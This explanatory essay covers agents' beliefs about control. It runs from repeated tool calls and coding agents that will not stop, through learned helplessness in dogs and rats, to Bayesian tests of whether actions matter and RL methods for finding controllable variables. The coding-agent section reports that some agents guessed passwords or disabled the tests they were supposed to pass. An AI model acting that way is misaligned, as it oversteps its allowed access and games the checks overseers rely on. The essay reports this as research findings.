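Some agents repeat a failed action exactly. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that Gemini-3-Flash, when it chose one step at a time, repeated an identical call at least once in 30–45% of tasks on two sets of questions. With a stricter search tool, the figure was 66.9% on one of them. When the model planned all its steps in advance, the rates on the two sets were 1.9% and 5.9%. Repeating a call makes sense if the tool fails at random, but not if the same request always returns the same empty result.

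Agents can repeat a failed action without any expectation that it will succeed. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) gave six very small models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, a record of a tool call and the error it had produced. The probability of the failed call, relative to three alternatives, rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of this increase remained when Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral acknowledgement. About 83% of the increase came from having the text of the call in the context, because language models tend to copy text they have just read. Replacing the exact call with a description of what went wrong removed most of the effect. It is unknown whether copying also explains the repeats of much larger models like Gemini-3-Flash.

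### Coding agents that cannot finish

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, studied persistence in eight more capable models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. They gave the models software bugs to fix and, in many runs, made success impossible without outside help, for example by making the files read-only. In 98.6% of such runs, the agent collected enough evidence to know that it needed help, usually within about eight steps. In a third of them, it carried on to the step limit, normally 80. A few agents tried to guess passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass.

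An agent had "enough evidence" here when its record met a rule the researchers had written, whether or not the agent had drawn the conclusion itself. These runs could therefore involve either a false belief or a failure to act on a true one. One result points towards the second explanation for some models. When Chen and colleagues added a tool for asking a human for help, with instructions on when to use it, the share of runs that reached the limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The tool gave the agents an acceptable way to stop, but it didn't repair anything or provide new evidence about the fault. It made almost no difference to Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used it.

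Chen and colleagues attribute the persistence to training that rewards agents for completing tasks. That is plausible, but their experiments did not test it, because they varied the obstacles and the tools rather than the training.

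## What is lost by concluding too early that actions do not matter?

A coding agent that gave up on every bug after one failed attempt would rarely waste 80 steps, but it would leave many fixable bugs in place. Its error would be the opposite of a false belief in control, because it would treat actions that work as useless. If the button does turn on the light, a learner that stops pressing it may never find that out.

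### Dogs that stopped trying

Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, studied this error in three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the first group hung in a harness and received 64 electric shocks, and could end each one by pressing a panel with their heads. Dogs in the second group received equally long shocks, but their panels did nothing. The third group received no shocks in the harness.

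The second group is a yoked control, which means that it received the same outcomes as the first group but had no influence over them. Any later difference between the two groups should therefore come from control and not from the shocks themselves. (In later experiments with rats, each yoked animal has its own partner. Here, each yoked dog received the first group's average shock length on that trial, 226 seconds in all.)

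Every dog then had ten trials in a box with a barrier across the middle. Dogs that had been in the harness began these trials a day later. In each trial, the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock began. A dog could avoid or end the shock by jumping the barrier. If it didn't jump, the shock lasted 50 seconds.

| Experience in the harness | Average time to jump (seconds) | Average failures in ten trials | Dogs that failed nine or ten times |
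|---|---|---|---|
| Could end the shocks | 27.0 | 2.6 | 0 of 8 |
| Yoked | 48.2 | 7.3 | 6 of 8 |
| No shocks | 25.9 | 2.3 | 1 of 8 |

A week later, Seligman and Maier tested the six worst yoked dogs again, and five of them failed on every trial.

Seligman and Maier called this "learned helplessness". They argued that the yoked dogs had learned that a shock was equally likely to end whether or not they responded, meaning that delta P was zero. This was true in the harness, and most of the dogs reasonably stopped pressing the panel after about 30 shocks. Their mistake was to apply the same lesson to the box, where responding could end the shock.

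A dog that never jumps gets no evidence that jumping works, but even one success was sometimes not enough. Some yoked dogs jumped, ended the shock, and then sat through the next one. Seligman and Maier suggested that having learned earlier that their actions did not matter made it harder for these dogs to connect the jump with the relief. In Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968), *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, the remedy was to force the dogs to make the escape response repeatedly.

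### Helplessness as the default

In 2016, Maier and Seligman reversed their explanation of passivity. They now think it is an unlearned response to prolonged shock, and that animals have to learn that they have control.

The evidence comes mostly from male rats that could end shocks to their tails by turning a wheel. In *From helplessness to controllability*, Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) explain that prolonged shock strongly activates brainstem cells that release serotonin, which makes a rat passive and fearful. If the rat can control the shock, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and suppresses the response.

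Two experiments support this account. In one, researchers silenced the prefrontal region in rats that could control the shocks. These rats turned the wheel as well as ever but were later as passive as yoked rats. In the other, researchers stimulated the region in yoked rats, which later escaped well despite never having had control over the shocks.

The new account also explains why helplessness usually fades within two or three days, which would be odd if helplessness were a learned belief. The change in the serotonin cells lasts only a few days. The five dogs that still failed after a week had received more shocks in the box itself in the meantime, which may have prolonged the effect. The protection from having had control lasts much longer. Rats that had been able to control shocks in adolescence still resisted the effects of uncontrollable ones 56 days later.

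Most dogs with no earlier shocks soon learned to jump, so calling passivity the "default" doesn't mean that animals are passive from the first shock. Having control also doesn't always protect an animal. Female rats learned to turn the wheel as well as males did, but were later as passive as if they had had no control. Baratta and colleagues found that the females relied on a brain system for habits, which doesn't track whether actions affect outcomes. When the researchers blocked one type of dopamine receptor, the females switched to the system that does, and control then protected them too.

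### What one setting teaches about the next

Even a learner without brain chemistry could have a reason to apply a lesson from one place to another. In 2009, Quentin Huys and Peter Dayan proposed a Bayesian account in which an animal enters each new environment with a prior about how much control it will have, based partly on past environments. On this account, helplessness can be a reasonable conclusion from unlucky experience.

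Suppose a learner counts the places where its actions worked and the places where they did not. If both counts start at 1, it gives a new place a 1/2 chance of being controllable. One uncontrollable place reduces this to 1/3, and four reduce it to 1/6. If both counts start at 1/4 instead, because the learner expects nearly all places to be alike, one uncontrollable place is enough to reduce the chance to 1/6. How much one uncontrollable place should lower the learner's estimate for other places therefore depends on how similar it thinks places are.

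Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan, in *Psychiatry*, show how such a prior affects exploration. They treat control as the reliability with which an action repeats its outcome. If a learner has tried a slot machine N times and received reward r on N(r) of them, it expects r next time with probability

P(r) = (α × B(r) + N(r)) / (α + N),

where B(r) gives every possible reward the same probability. A low α means that the learner expects a lot of control, because it relies almost entirely on past results.

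In their example, rewards range from 1 to 5, and a familiar machine has paid 2 twice and 4 three times, for an average of 3.2. An untried machine should pay 3 on average. With one pull left, the familiar machine is the better choice. With two pulls left, a learner with α close to 0 expects 6.4 from staying with the familiar machine. If it tries the new one, it expects 3 from the first pull. It can then stay if that pull paid 4 or 5 and otherwise go back, so it expects 3.72 from the second pull and 6.72 in total. A learner with a very high α thinks the first result is almost no help in predicting the second, so it sees no reason to explore.

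Huys and colleagues admit that reliability is only a rough measure of control. If every action reliably led to the same outcome, the learner could predict that outcome but not influence it.

They tested the idea with 17 healthy people and 15 with major depression, who chose between slot machines in 100 rooms of an imaginary casino. The machines were erratic in the first 50 rooms and fairly reliable in the rest. People with higher scores on a hopelessness questionnaire behaved as if they expected less control, especially after the erratic first half. The groups were small, and only the healthy participants could earn money from their points, which might also have affected how they played. *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour* provides further evidence that people bring initial beliefs about control to a task. Participants could take a costly action that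 might prevent a bad outcome, and their initial belief that it would work was fairly stable across two different tasks and two occasions.

In *Causal inference and learned helplessness*, Hew and Bramley had 93 participants move sliders to keep another quantity within a target range. Participants lost 1 point for each move and earned 5 for each moment in the range. In training, the sliders worked well for some people and weakly and erratically for others. In the test that followed, the sliders worked equally well for everyone, but people who had had little control in training made about 4.6 fewer moves per 30-step round than the others. Widening the target range, which made rewards more frequent, had no significant effect on how often people acted. In an earlier experiment that Hew and Bramley cite, the frequency of rewards mattered more than actual control, so the cause of this kind of passivity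 in people is still disputed.

### Twins made of software

Two dogs differ in many ways besides control, so *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) used identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with about 0.6 billion parameters. Each copy played a game in which it gave two answers, each either A or B. One copy earned a reward 90% of the time if it answered B and then A, and 10% of the time otherwise. Its yoked twin received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Either copy also lost 0.2 for answering B first, to represent the effort of pressing a panel.

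Across eight pairs, the copies with control gave the rewarded answer in 4,039 of 4,096 rounds. The yoked copies gave it in 634, and more than half the time they answered A twice, which carried no penalty. That was the right thing for them to learn, because their answers had no effect on their rewards.

Schulz then trained every copy on a new game with different answer symbols. The copies with control learned faster. Their expected reward improved by an average of 4.0 percentage points more than that of their yoked twins, and they improved more in all eight pairs. The advantage was 3.0 points with eight other starting versions of the model and 3.9 points with Qwen3-1.7B, a model about three times as large. After 16 updates, the yoked copies had roughly caught up.

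To find out whether having control had helped or lacking it had hurt, Schulz added copies that had received no rewards in the first game.

| Comparison | Difference in improvement (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Control compared with yoked | 3.24 | 2.38 to 4.09 |
| Control compared with no rewards | 3.81 | 3.29 to 4.34 |
| Yoked compared with no rewards | 0.56 | −0.22 to 1.50 |

The copies with control benefited from it, while their yoked twins suffered little or no harm from lacking it. This fits the 2016 account better than the original one, because the important learning took place in the copies that had control. But the yoked models did not become helpless as the yoked dogs did. The yoked dogs did much worse than dogs that had received no shocks, while dogs with control did about as well as the unshocked dogs. Schulz points out that the models have no stress response, and regards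 the models' gain as a separate effect of control.

Much of that gain may come from practice. When Schulz trained other copies on the answers that the copies with control had given, but without the rewards, they gained 3.35 of the 3.81 points. In a second experiment, Schulz therefore gave both twins the same answers, written in advance, and the same number of rewards. The rewards always followed the same answer for one twin and followed answers at random for the other. The twin with consistent rewards learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs, by 8.7 points on average. Schulz reports no comparison with unrewarded copies in this experiment, so we can't tell whether consistent rewards helped, random rewards harmed, or both. Any training that pushes a model consistently in one direction might have the same effect. The results concern how quickly a model learns, and don't show that either twin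 expected its answers to matter.

### When is it worth assuming control?

Let q be the probability that an action works, b the benefit if it does, and c the cost of trying. Acting gains qb − c on average and doing nothing gains 0, so acting pays when

q × b > c, or q > c/b.

If the possible benefit is 100 times as large as the downside of acting, a 2% chance of success is enough to justify acting, even though 98 out of 100 such actions will achieve nothing. Someone who follows this rule may be right to act each time but look superstitious most of the time.

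Under this rule, a low prior alone can't easily explain the dogs' passivity. A successful jump saves a dog up to 50 seconds of shock. Even if the dog thinks a jump has only a 1/6 chance of working, it should jump unless the effort is as bad as about eight seconds of shock. The yoked dogs must have thought success extremely unlikely, found the effort extremely unpleasant, or not weighed the two at all. A stress response seems a better explanation for their passivity. A lower prior could more easily explain the modest drop in activity among Hew and Bramley's participants.

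For a learner that can act repeatedly and see the results, the threshold is much lower than c/b. Suppose it knows that the light comes on by itself half the time, and wonders whether a press makes the light certain. In a single round, a press that costs 0.1 is worthwhile only if q, the probability that the button works, is above 0.2. But with 1,000 rounds ahead, the learner can press until the first dark round, which proves that the button is dead. If the button is dead, this takes two presses on average and costs 0.2. If it works, the learner gains 0.4 a round, or 400 in total. So trying is worthwhile if the odds that the button works are better than 1 to 2,000.

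This kind of optimism does little harm because the learner will quickly find out if it is wrong. But a learner that starts out equally favourable to a self-confirming belief, such as the 50–0 belief, could lose 0.1 a round for ever.

### Why evolution might favour some superstition

Biologists have used similar reasoning to explain why superstition is common. In 2007, Jan Beck and Wolfgang Forstmeier compared learning from coincidences to choosing a significance level in statistics. An animal that demands strong evidence will miss real connections, and one that accepts weak evidence will see connections that don't exist. No threshold avoids both errors, so they argued that some superstition is an inevitable by-product of being able to learn from coincidences. Their model had no equations.

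Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko gave a mathematical version in 2009. They derived a condition much like q × b > c and showed that natural selection can favour frequent mistakes if an occasional correct response brings a large enough benefit. Mistakes should be most common when a real connection is possible but fairly unlikely. If q is below c/b, an animal doesn't respond at all. If q is just above c/b, most responses are wasted, and the wasted share becomes small as a connection becomes nearly certain.

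They also showed that selection can favour responding to something that never matters, if an animal can't tell it apart from something that does. Suppose fleeing from one kind of rustle saves an animal's life 4% of the time and fleeing from another never does. If the two are equally common and sound the same, fleeing saves its life 2% of the time, so an animal with a threshold of 1% should flee from both.

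In 2011, Kevin Abbott and Thomas Sherratt added learning. The animal in their model has a limited number of trials, and in each one it weighs the immediate payoff of an action against what it would learn from the result. Superstition was more common when the downside of acting was small relative to the apparent benefit, and when the animal's prior favoured it. Having more trials could make superstition more or less likely, depending on the prior.

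All three accounts support a general way of learning, but they don't imply that any particular superstition is useful. A threshold that suited an animal's ancestors may also be wrong where the harms or benefits have changed.

### When persistence helps and when it hurts

In a second experiment by Seligman and Maier, early experience of control led dogs to waste effort later, but it also kept them from becoming helpless. Nine dogs first learned to escape shocks in the box, and the next day received shocks in the harness that they could not end. They pressed the useless panels more than dogs that had not first learned to escape. But when they returned to the box on the third day, they escaped as well as dogs that had never had uncontrollable shocks. Dogs whose first shocks in the box had been inescapable were not protected in this way.

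In *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, Studer, Geniole and colleagues (2020) looked for similar effects in people. In their first experiment, 70 volunteers tried to turn on a light bulb by choosing between two buttons, neither of which had any effect. The bulb lit up in 30%, 50% or 70% of trials, which gave people weaker or stronger illusions of control. Everyone then played for money and could stop at any time. The bulb now had a 50% chance of lighting up on each trial, and the reward shrank from 10 cents to 1 cent.

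The three groups played for an average of 148, 159 and 169 trials, out of a possible 200. They paid nothing to continue, so playing longer could only add to their earnings. But by the end they earned only about half a cent per trial on average, so people with a better use for their time might have been right to stop earlier.

In the second experiment, 99 men played the same useless game, in which the bulb lit up in either 25% or 75% of trials, and then competed against a fictitious opponent. They paid a nonrefundable 2-cent entry fee to compete and could bet up to 5 cents a round. Their own chance of a light was always 50%, while the opponent's rose from 50% to 80%. By the end, a player could expect to win about 10% of rounds and lose 40%. Men who had seen frequent lights stayed in the competition for about 18 more rounds than men who had seen few. They also finished with about 40 cents less,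 although this difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.06).

It is less clear that a belief in control caused the extra persistence. Studer and colleagues changed how often the bulb lit up, so people may have continued because they expected it to light up more, whether or not they thought they controlled it. Ratings of control statistically accounted for most of the effect in the first experiment but none of it in the second.

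A useless act can also become worthwhile for reasons unrelated to the belief behind it. *The emergence of a new pilgrimage as an assurance game* (Restrepo Ochoa and Moya, 2025) describes a mountain ridge in Peru where people began to gather around 2014 to worship a face of Jesus in the rock. In the most common story of its origin, a miner prayed there on his way to a gold mine and came back rich. In the paper's simulations, people use Bayes' rule to learn from their own and others' fortunes whether the journey is worth making. If enough early pilgrims happen to have a good year, others join them, and once the group is large enough, all the pilgrims gain from taking part together. The journey is then worthwhile, even though it has no effect on anyone's luck at the mine. Without that shared benefit, the same unpredictable fortunes could lead people to abandon the pilgrimage. The shared benefit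 is an assumption of the model, so the simulations can't show whether the real pilgrims are better off.

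## How can a learner test whether its actions matter?

A learner that misjudges whether its actions matter may persist too long or give up too early, and it could avoid both mistakes by testing whether its actions affect the outcome. Psychologists can compare an animal with a yoked partner, which receives the same outcomes but cannot control them. A learner on its own has to act in some rounds and hold back in others, then compare the outcomes and judge how strong the evidence is.

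### Weighing the record

Suppose the learner doesn't know how often the light comes on, with or without a press. Under "no influence", the light has the same unknown probability of coming on in every round. Under "influence", there are two separate unknown probabilities, one for rounds with a press and one for rounds without. Before seeing any evidence, the learner considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely for each unknown probability.

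The Bayes factor, by which the learner multiplies its prior odds, is the probability of the record under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. With a single unknown probability, the chance of any particular sequence of n rounds with y lights is

1 / ((n + 1) × C(n, y)),

where C(n, y) is the number of ways to choose which y of the n rounds have the light.

Suppose the learner presses ten times and skips ten times, and the light comes on five times in each set. Under "influence", each set has a probability of 1/(11 × 252), or 1/2,772, so the whole record has a probability of 1/7,683,984. Under "no influence", the 20 rounds form a single set with ten lights, so the record has a probability of 1/(21 × 184,756), or 1/3,879,876. The record therefore favours no influence by only about 2 to 1.

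If the learner presses 20 times and never skips, the factor is exactly 1, however often the light came on, because each hypothesis then has just one unknown to fit to the same 20 rounds. Russo's action-influence has the same limitation, since it is zero both for a dead button and for a learner that always presses. A lopsided record is nearly as uninformative. If the light came on in half of a million presses and in one of two skips, the record would favour no influence by only about 1.5 to 1.

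The table shows how the evidence grows when the record matches the true odds exactly.

| Presses, with as many skips | Dead button (50% / 50%) | Working button (60% with a press / 40% without) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 to 1 for no influence | 1.4 to 1 for no influence |
| 50 | 4 to 1 for no influence | 1.8 to 1 for influence |
| 100 | 5.7 to 1 for no influence | 9 to 1 for influence |
| 500 | 12.6 to 1 for no influence | 42 million to 1 for influence |

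The two columns grow at different rates because "no influence" is a special case of "influence" in which the two probabilities are equal. If the button works, no single probability fits both kinds of round, so each round multiplies the odds against "no influence" by a roughly constant factor, and the evidence grows exponentially. If the button is dead, "influence" still fits the record when its two probabilities are nearly equal. It does worse only because most of its prior was on pairs of probabilities that turned out to be wrong. After n rounds, the data are consistent with differences of up to about 1/√n between the two probabilities, and the share of the prior in that range shrinks at the same rate. The evidence for no influence therefore grows only as √n.

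An approximation by the statistician Harold Jeffreys, which Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers (2026) revive in *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values*, puts both rates in one line:

Bayes factor for no influence ≈ A × √n × exp(−W/2).

Here A depends on the prior, and W is the square of the estimated effect divided by its standard error. If the button does nothing, W averages about 1 regardless of the record's length, so the formula changes with n mainly through √n. If the button works, W grows in proportion to n, and the exponential term dominates.

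Since W varies by chance, a button that has no effect can also appear to have one. With 50 presses and 50 skips, such a button produces a gap as large as 60% against 40% in about one record in 18.

### Zero influence or too little to pay for

Although evidence that the influence is exactly zero grows slowly, the learner can stop pressing long before it is confident that the button has no effect, because pressing is worthwhile only if its influence is above 0.1. After 500 presses and 500 skips, with the light on in half of each, the odds that the influence is exactly zero have improved by a factor of only 12.6. But even if the learner assumes it has some influence, the probability that this influence exceeds 0.1 is below 1 in 1,000.

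The figures also depend on the prior. *A Puzzle of Proportions* (Dablander, Huth and colleagues, 2021) compares the uniform priors used here with an alternative in which learning one probability also changes what the learner expects of the other. With 100 rounds of each kind and the light on in half of them, the uniform priors favour no influence by 5.70 to 1 and the alternative by 3.67 to 1. If the light never comes on, the uniform priors favour no influence by 50.75 to 1 and the alternative by 1.40 to 1.

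The two methods can support opposite conclusions. In a large trial of aspirin, 26 of 11,034 people on a placebo died of a heart attack, compared with 10 of 11,037 on aspirin. With uniform priors, these data favour no effect by about 20 to 1, while with the other method they favour an effect by about 5 to 1. Uniform priors assign high probability to large differences, so a drop from 0.24% to 0.09% fits better with no difference. Dablander and colleagues recommend the other method as the default, and it is probably the better choice for a learner whose light rarely comes on.

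Evidence for no influence builds up faster with another kind of prior. *On the use of non-local prior densities in Bayesian hypothesis tests* (Johnson and Rossell, 2010) proposed that "influence" should give almost no weight to differences close to zero, so that its predictions are no longer nearly the same as those of "no influence". With the simplest such prior, quadrupling the record multiplies the evidence for a dead button by about 8 instead of 2, but the learner is slower to recognise a real effect. *Enhanced Objective Bayesian Testing for the Equality of Two Proportions* (Consonni, Forster and La Rocca, 2010) reduces this problem by moving some of the prior back towards small differences, though never to zero itself.

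### Do actions change what comes next?

A learner can use the same comparison to test whether its actions affect later situations. The answer determines which kind of algorithm it should use. A contextual bandit method maximizes only the immediate reward, so it may never find the best policy if actions have later effects. An MDP method plans ahead, but it wastes time trying to learn later effects when there are none.

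Zhang, Gottesman and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bandit Structure in Markov Decision Processes*, describe a learner that infers which case it is in by comparing two hypotheses. The first is that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state, and the second is that each action in a state has its own set of probabilities. With two actions, two possible next states and uniform priors, the Bayes factor for a state is the same as for the button, with "next state" in place of "light". A state in which the learner has always taken the same action contributes a factor of 1.

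The learner gives the first hypothesis, the bandit case, a prior probability, which was 0.5 in the experiments, and updates it by Bayes' rule. At the start of each episode, it chooses the bandit method with the updated probability and the MDP method otherwise. Both methods learn from all the data. If both are forms of Thompson sampling, the procedure is Thompson sampling with extra prior weight on the bandit case, so a known bound on average regret applies. The designer can make the test more sensitive by excluding variables that actions obviously can't affect, such as the weather.

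Zhang and colleagues tested the method in two simulations, repeating each 100 times. In RiverSwim, an agent moves along a row of six states and must swim against the current for several steps to reach a large reward. In the other simulation, a phone app decides several times a day whether to send a message encouraging its user to take a walk. A message usually increases walking straight away, but it can also change whether the user stays engaged with the app. For each simulation, they also made a bandit version, in which actions had no effect on later states, and mixtures of the original and bandit versions.

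In the bandit versions, the method had lower regret than an MDP method. In the full versions, it did better than the bandit method and often about as well as the MDP method. The exception was the phone app with intermediate-strength effects, where the plain MDP method did better.

The reason may be that the Bayes factor needs a lot of data to detect a weak effect. Even at full strength, a message changes the chance of any particular combination of engagement and step goal by at most 15 percentage points, and in the mixtures by less. If pressing a button raises the chance of a light from 45% to 55%, and the learner's record matches those odds exactly, the Bayes factor will favour no influence until the learner has made about 210 presses and 210 skips. Until a learner has enough evidence of a weak effect, it often uses the bandit method, which ignores the future. This may also slow the test,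 because once the learner settles on one action in a state, it can no longer compare actions there.

The method assumes that the rules of the environment stay the same and that there is a manageable list of separate states.

An algorithm can also benefit from bandit structure without testing for it. *Problem Dependent Reinforcement Learning Bounds Which Can Identify Bandit Structure in MDPs* (Zanette and Brunskill, 2018) studies an MDP algorithm that explores less when its estimates of future reward differ little between states. If actions don't affect later states, a mistake loses at most one step's reward, so these differences become small as the algorithm learns. With S states, A actions, T total steps and H steps per episode, the main term of its regret bound is √(SAT) in a contextual bandit and H√(SAT) in a general MDP. *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning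 without Domain Knowledge* (2019) reaches the same main term with a newer algorithm, EULER.

The bound has other terms that don't grow with √T but start out very large, especially if some states are rare. In the bandit version of RiverSwim with 100-step episodes, these terms exceed the main term for roughly the first 28 trillion steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Actual regret can be much lower than the bound, but Zhang and colleagues found that both algorithms had higher regret than their own method, which they attribute to loose confidence bounds.

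### Which variables respond?

A robot may receive a hundred or more measurements at every step, and its actions may affect only some of them. Correlation doesn't reliably show which ones, because a hidden factor can affect both the robot's actions and a sensor reading, like the humming machine that made a button that did nothing look useful.

Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026) propose a test in *Discovering What You Can Control*, called Interventional Boundary Discovery. A variable o is within the agent's influence if, for some action u and some delay h,

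P(o at time t + h | do(action at time t = u)) ≠ P(o at time t + h).

The "do" means that something independent of the hidden factor sets the action. The test runs as follows:

1. The robot makes 80 runs of 200 steps with smooth, wave-like movements, and 80 more with completely random actions.
2. For each variable, the program calculates the average size of its changes over 1, 5 and 10 steps in each run.
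3. A standard statistical test checks whether these averages differ between the two sets of runs.
4. The program corrects for the number of tests, since 50 unresponsive variables tested at the usual 5% level would produce two or three false alarms.
5. It removes the variables that showed no difference, and an ordinary reinforcement learner trains on the rest.

Liu and colleagues added 6, 50 or 100 irrelevant variables to six simulated robot tasks, and designed many of these variables to resemble the robot's real measurements. Across 12 combinations, an average of 95% of the variables the test selected really responded (precision), and the test selected an average of 95% of the responsive variables (recall). The table shows the average reward after training. The passive filters choose variables from recorded data, without random actions.

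| Task and number of added variables | All variables | Best of three passive filters | After the test | Only the true variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching arm, 50 | 12 | 12 | 929 | 925 |
| Running robot, 50 | 113 | 70 | 479 | 472 |
| Walking robot, 100 | 414 | 87 | 842 | 785 |
| Spinning an object, 50 | 365 | 4 | 587 | 775 |

Performance reportedly matched that of a learner given only the true variables in 11 of the 12 cases. With only six added variables, the test helped the reaching arm, whose average reward rose from 748 to 939, but not the walking or running robot. It also did not help a hopping robot, which failed even when given only the true variables.

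In another experiment, a hidden process influenced both the robot's actions and 12 of the added variables. A filter that chose variables by their correlation with the actions wrongly kept 8.5 of the 12 on average, while the test with random actions kept almost none.

In this experiment, about 8.7% of the variables the test selected were false discoveries, above the 5% target. A stricter correction eliminated them and reduced recall by only two percentage points. The test can also miss a variable if actions affect its average level but not its step-to-step changes. When Liu and colleagues added six such variables to the reaching task, the test found none of them. Adding a comparison of average levels found all six.

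### Uncontrollable but still useful

Removing every variable that doesn't respond to actions worked in these experiments because the added variables were irrelevant by design. It would be a mistake at the dam, where the operator can't affect the weather but needs to know about it.

In *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) therefore distinguish three kinds of variable. The water level is controllable. The weather is uncontrollable but relevant to control, because it affects the water level. The colour of the control-room walls is neither controllable nor relevant to control. The researchers want an agent to keep the first two kinds and ignore the third, without using a reward to learn which ones matter.

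Their agent maximises empowerment, which measures how reliably one could tell from a later state which behaviour the agent had chosen:

empowerment = maximum over ways of choosing Z of MI(Z; later state | starting state),

where Z is the chosen behaviour and MI is mutual information. If the button is dead, the light reveals nothing about whether the learner pressed, and empowerment is 0 bits. If the light comes on exactly when the learner presses, it is 1 bit. Under the 80–20 belief, it would be about 0.28 bits.

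The agent practises many behaviours while a network is trained to identify each one from the starting state and a later state. The colour of the walls doesn't help with this, so the network's internal summary of a state can leave it out. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that the summary ignores irrelevant variables if both it and the agent's behaviour use no more information than they need. They added random noise to the agent's observations in experiments with a maze, a simulated ant and a kitchen seen through a camera. The summaries were at least roughly 1,000 times as sensitive to the relevant variables as to the noise. Agents that learned later tasks from these summaries also earned more reward than agents that used the noisy observations.

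A network that ignores irrelevant variables may still miss relevant ones. The network learns one summary of what the agent can do from a state and another of how the agent could have got there. An open door and a locked one may look the same in the second summary but not in the first. Bastankhah and colleagues give examples in which even both summaries together miss something relevant. Their guarantee against this holds only if relevant variables change without randomness and any two outcomes can be reached from some common starting point. Their theory also assumes that the agent can observe the whole state.

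### What the tests cost

A learner that has always pressed a dead button loses nothing by testing it, because each skipped press saves 0.1. If the 80–20 belief is correct, each skip instead loses 0.5 on average, so ten skips lose about 5. Those ten skips and ten presses would typically give odds of about 16 to 1 that the button has an influence. Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how patient the learner is, as with the 50–0 belief.

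The learner would need much more data to get strong evidence that pressing has exactly zero influence. To reach 100 to 1, it would need about 31,000 presses and as many skips, and the presses would cost 3,100 in total.

The method of Zhang and colleagues saves effort by having no separate testing period, so it loses reward only while using the wrong algorithm. But an algorithm that mainly pursues reward may not try the alternatives often enough to settle the question. *Power Constrained Bandits* (2020) addresses this conflict in health apps. Its algorithms guarantee a sufficient chance of detecting a treatment effect, if there is one, while keeping regret as low as possible.

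Interventional Boundary Discovery takes 32,000 steps, about a tenth as many as the training that follows, and the robot ignores reward during those steps. In a simulator this takes two or three minutes. On a real robot, random movements could damage the machine or hurt someone, so the test needs a safe way to override the robot's normal actions. Empowerment poses a similar risk, because it rewards an agent for finding ways to change its surroundings, and some changes may be harmful.

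All these tests can miss delayed effects. If a press affects the next round's light instead of the current one, comparing each press with the light that immediately follows will show a delta P of zero. Interventional Boundary Discovery can miss effects that build up slowly, and it can't detect any that take longer than its 200-step runs. Zhang and colleagues compare each state only with the next, so their method could overlook a user's growing annoyance if the app doesn't record it. A learner can check more delays, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If it tests a button that does nothing at 20 different delays, using the usual 5% significance level each time, it will get at least one false alarm nearly two-thirds of the time.
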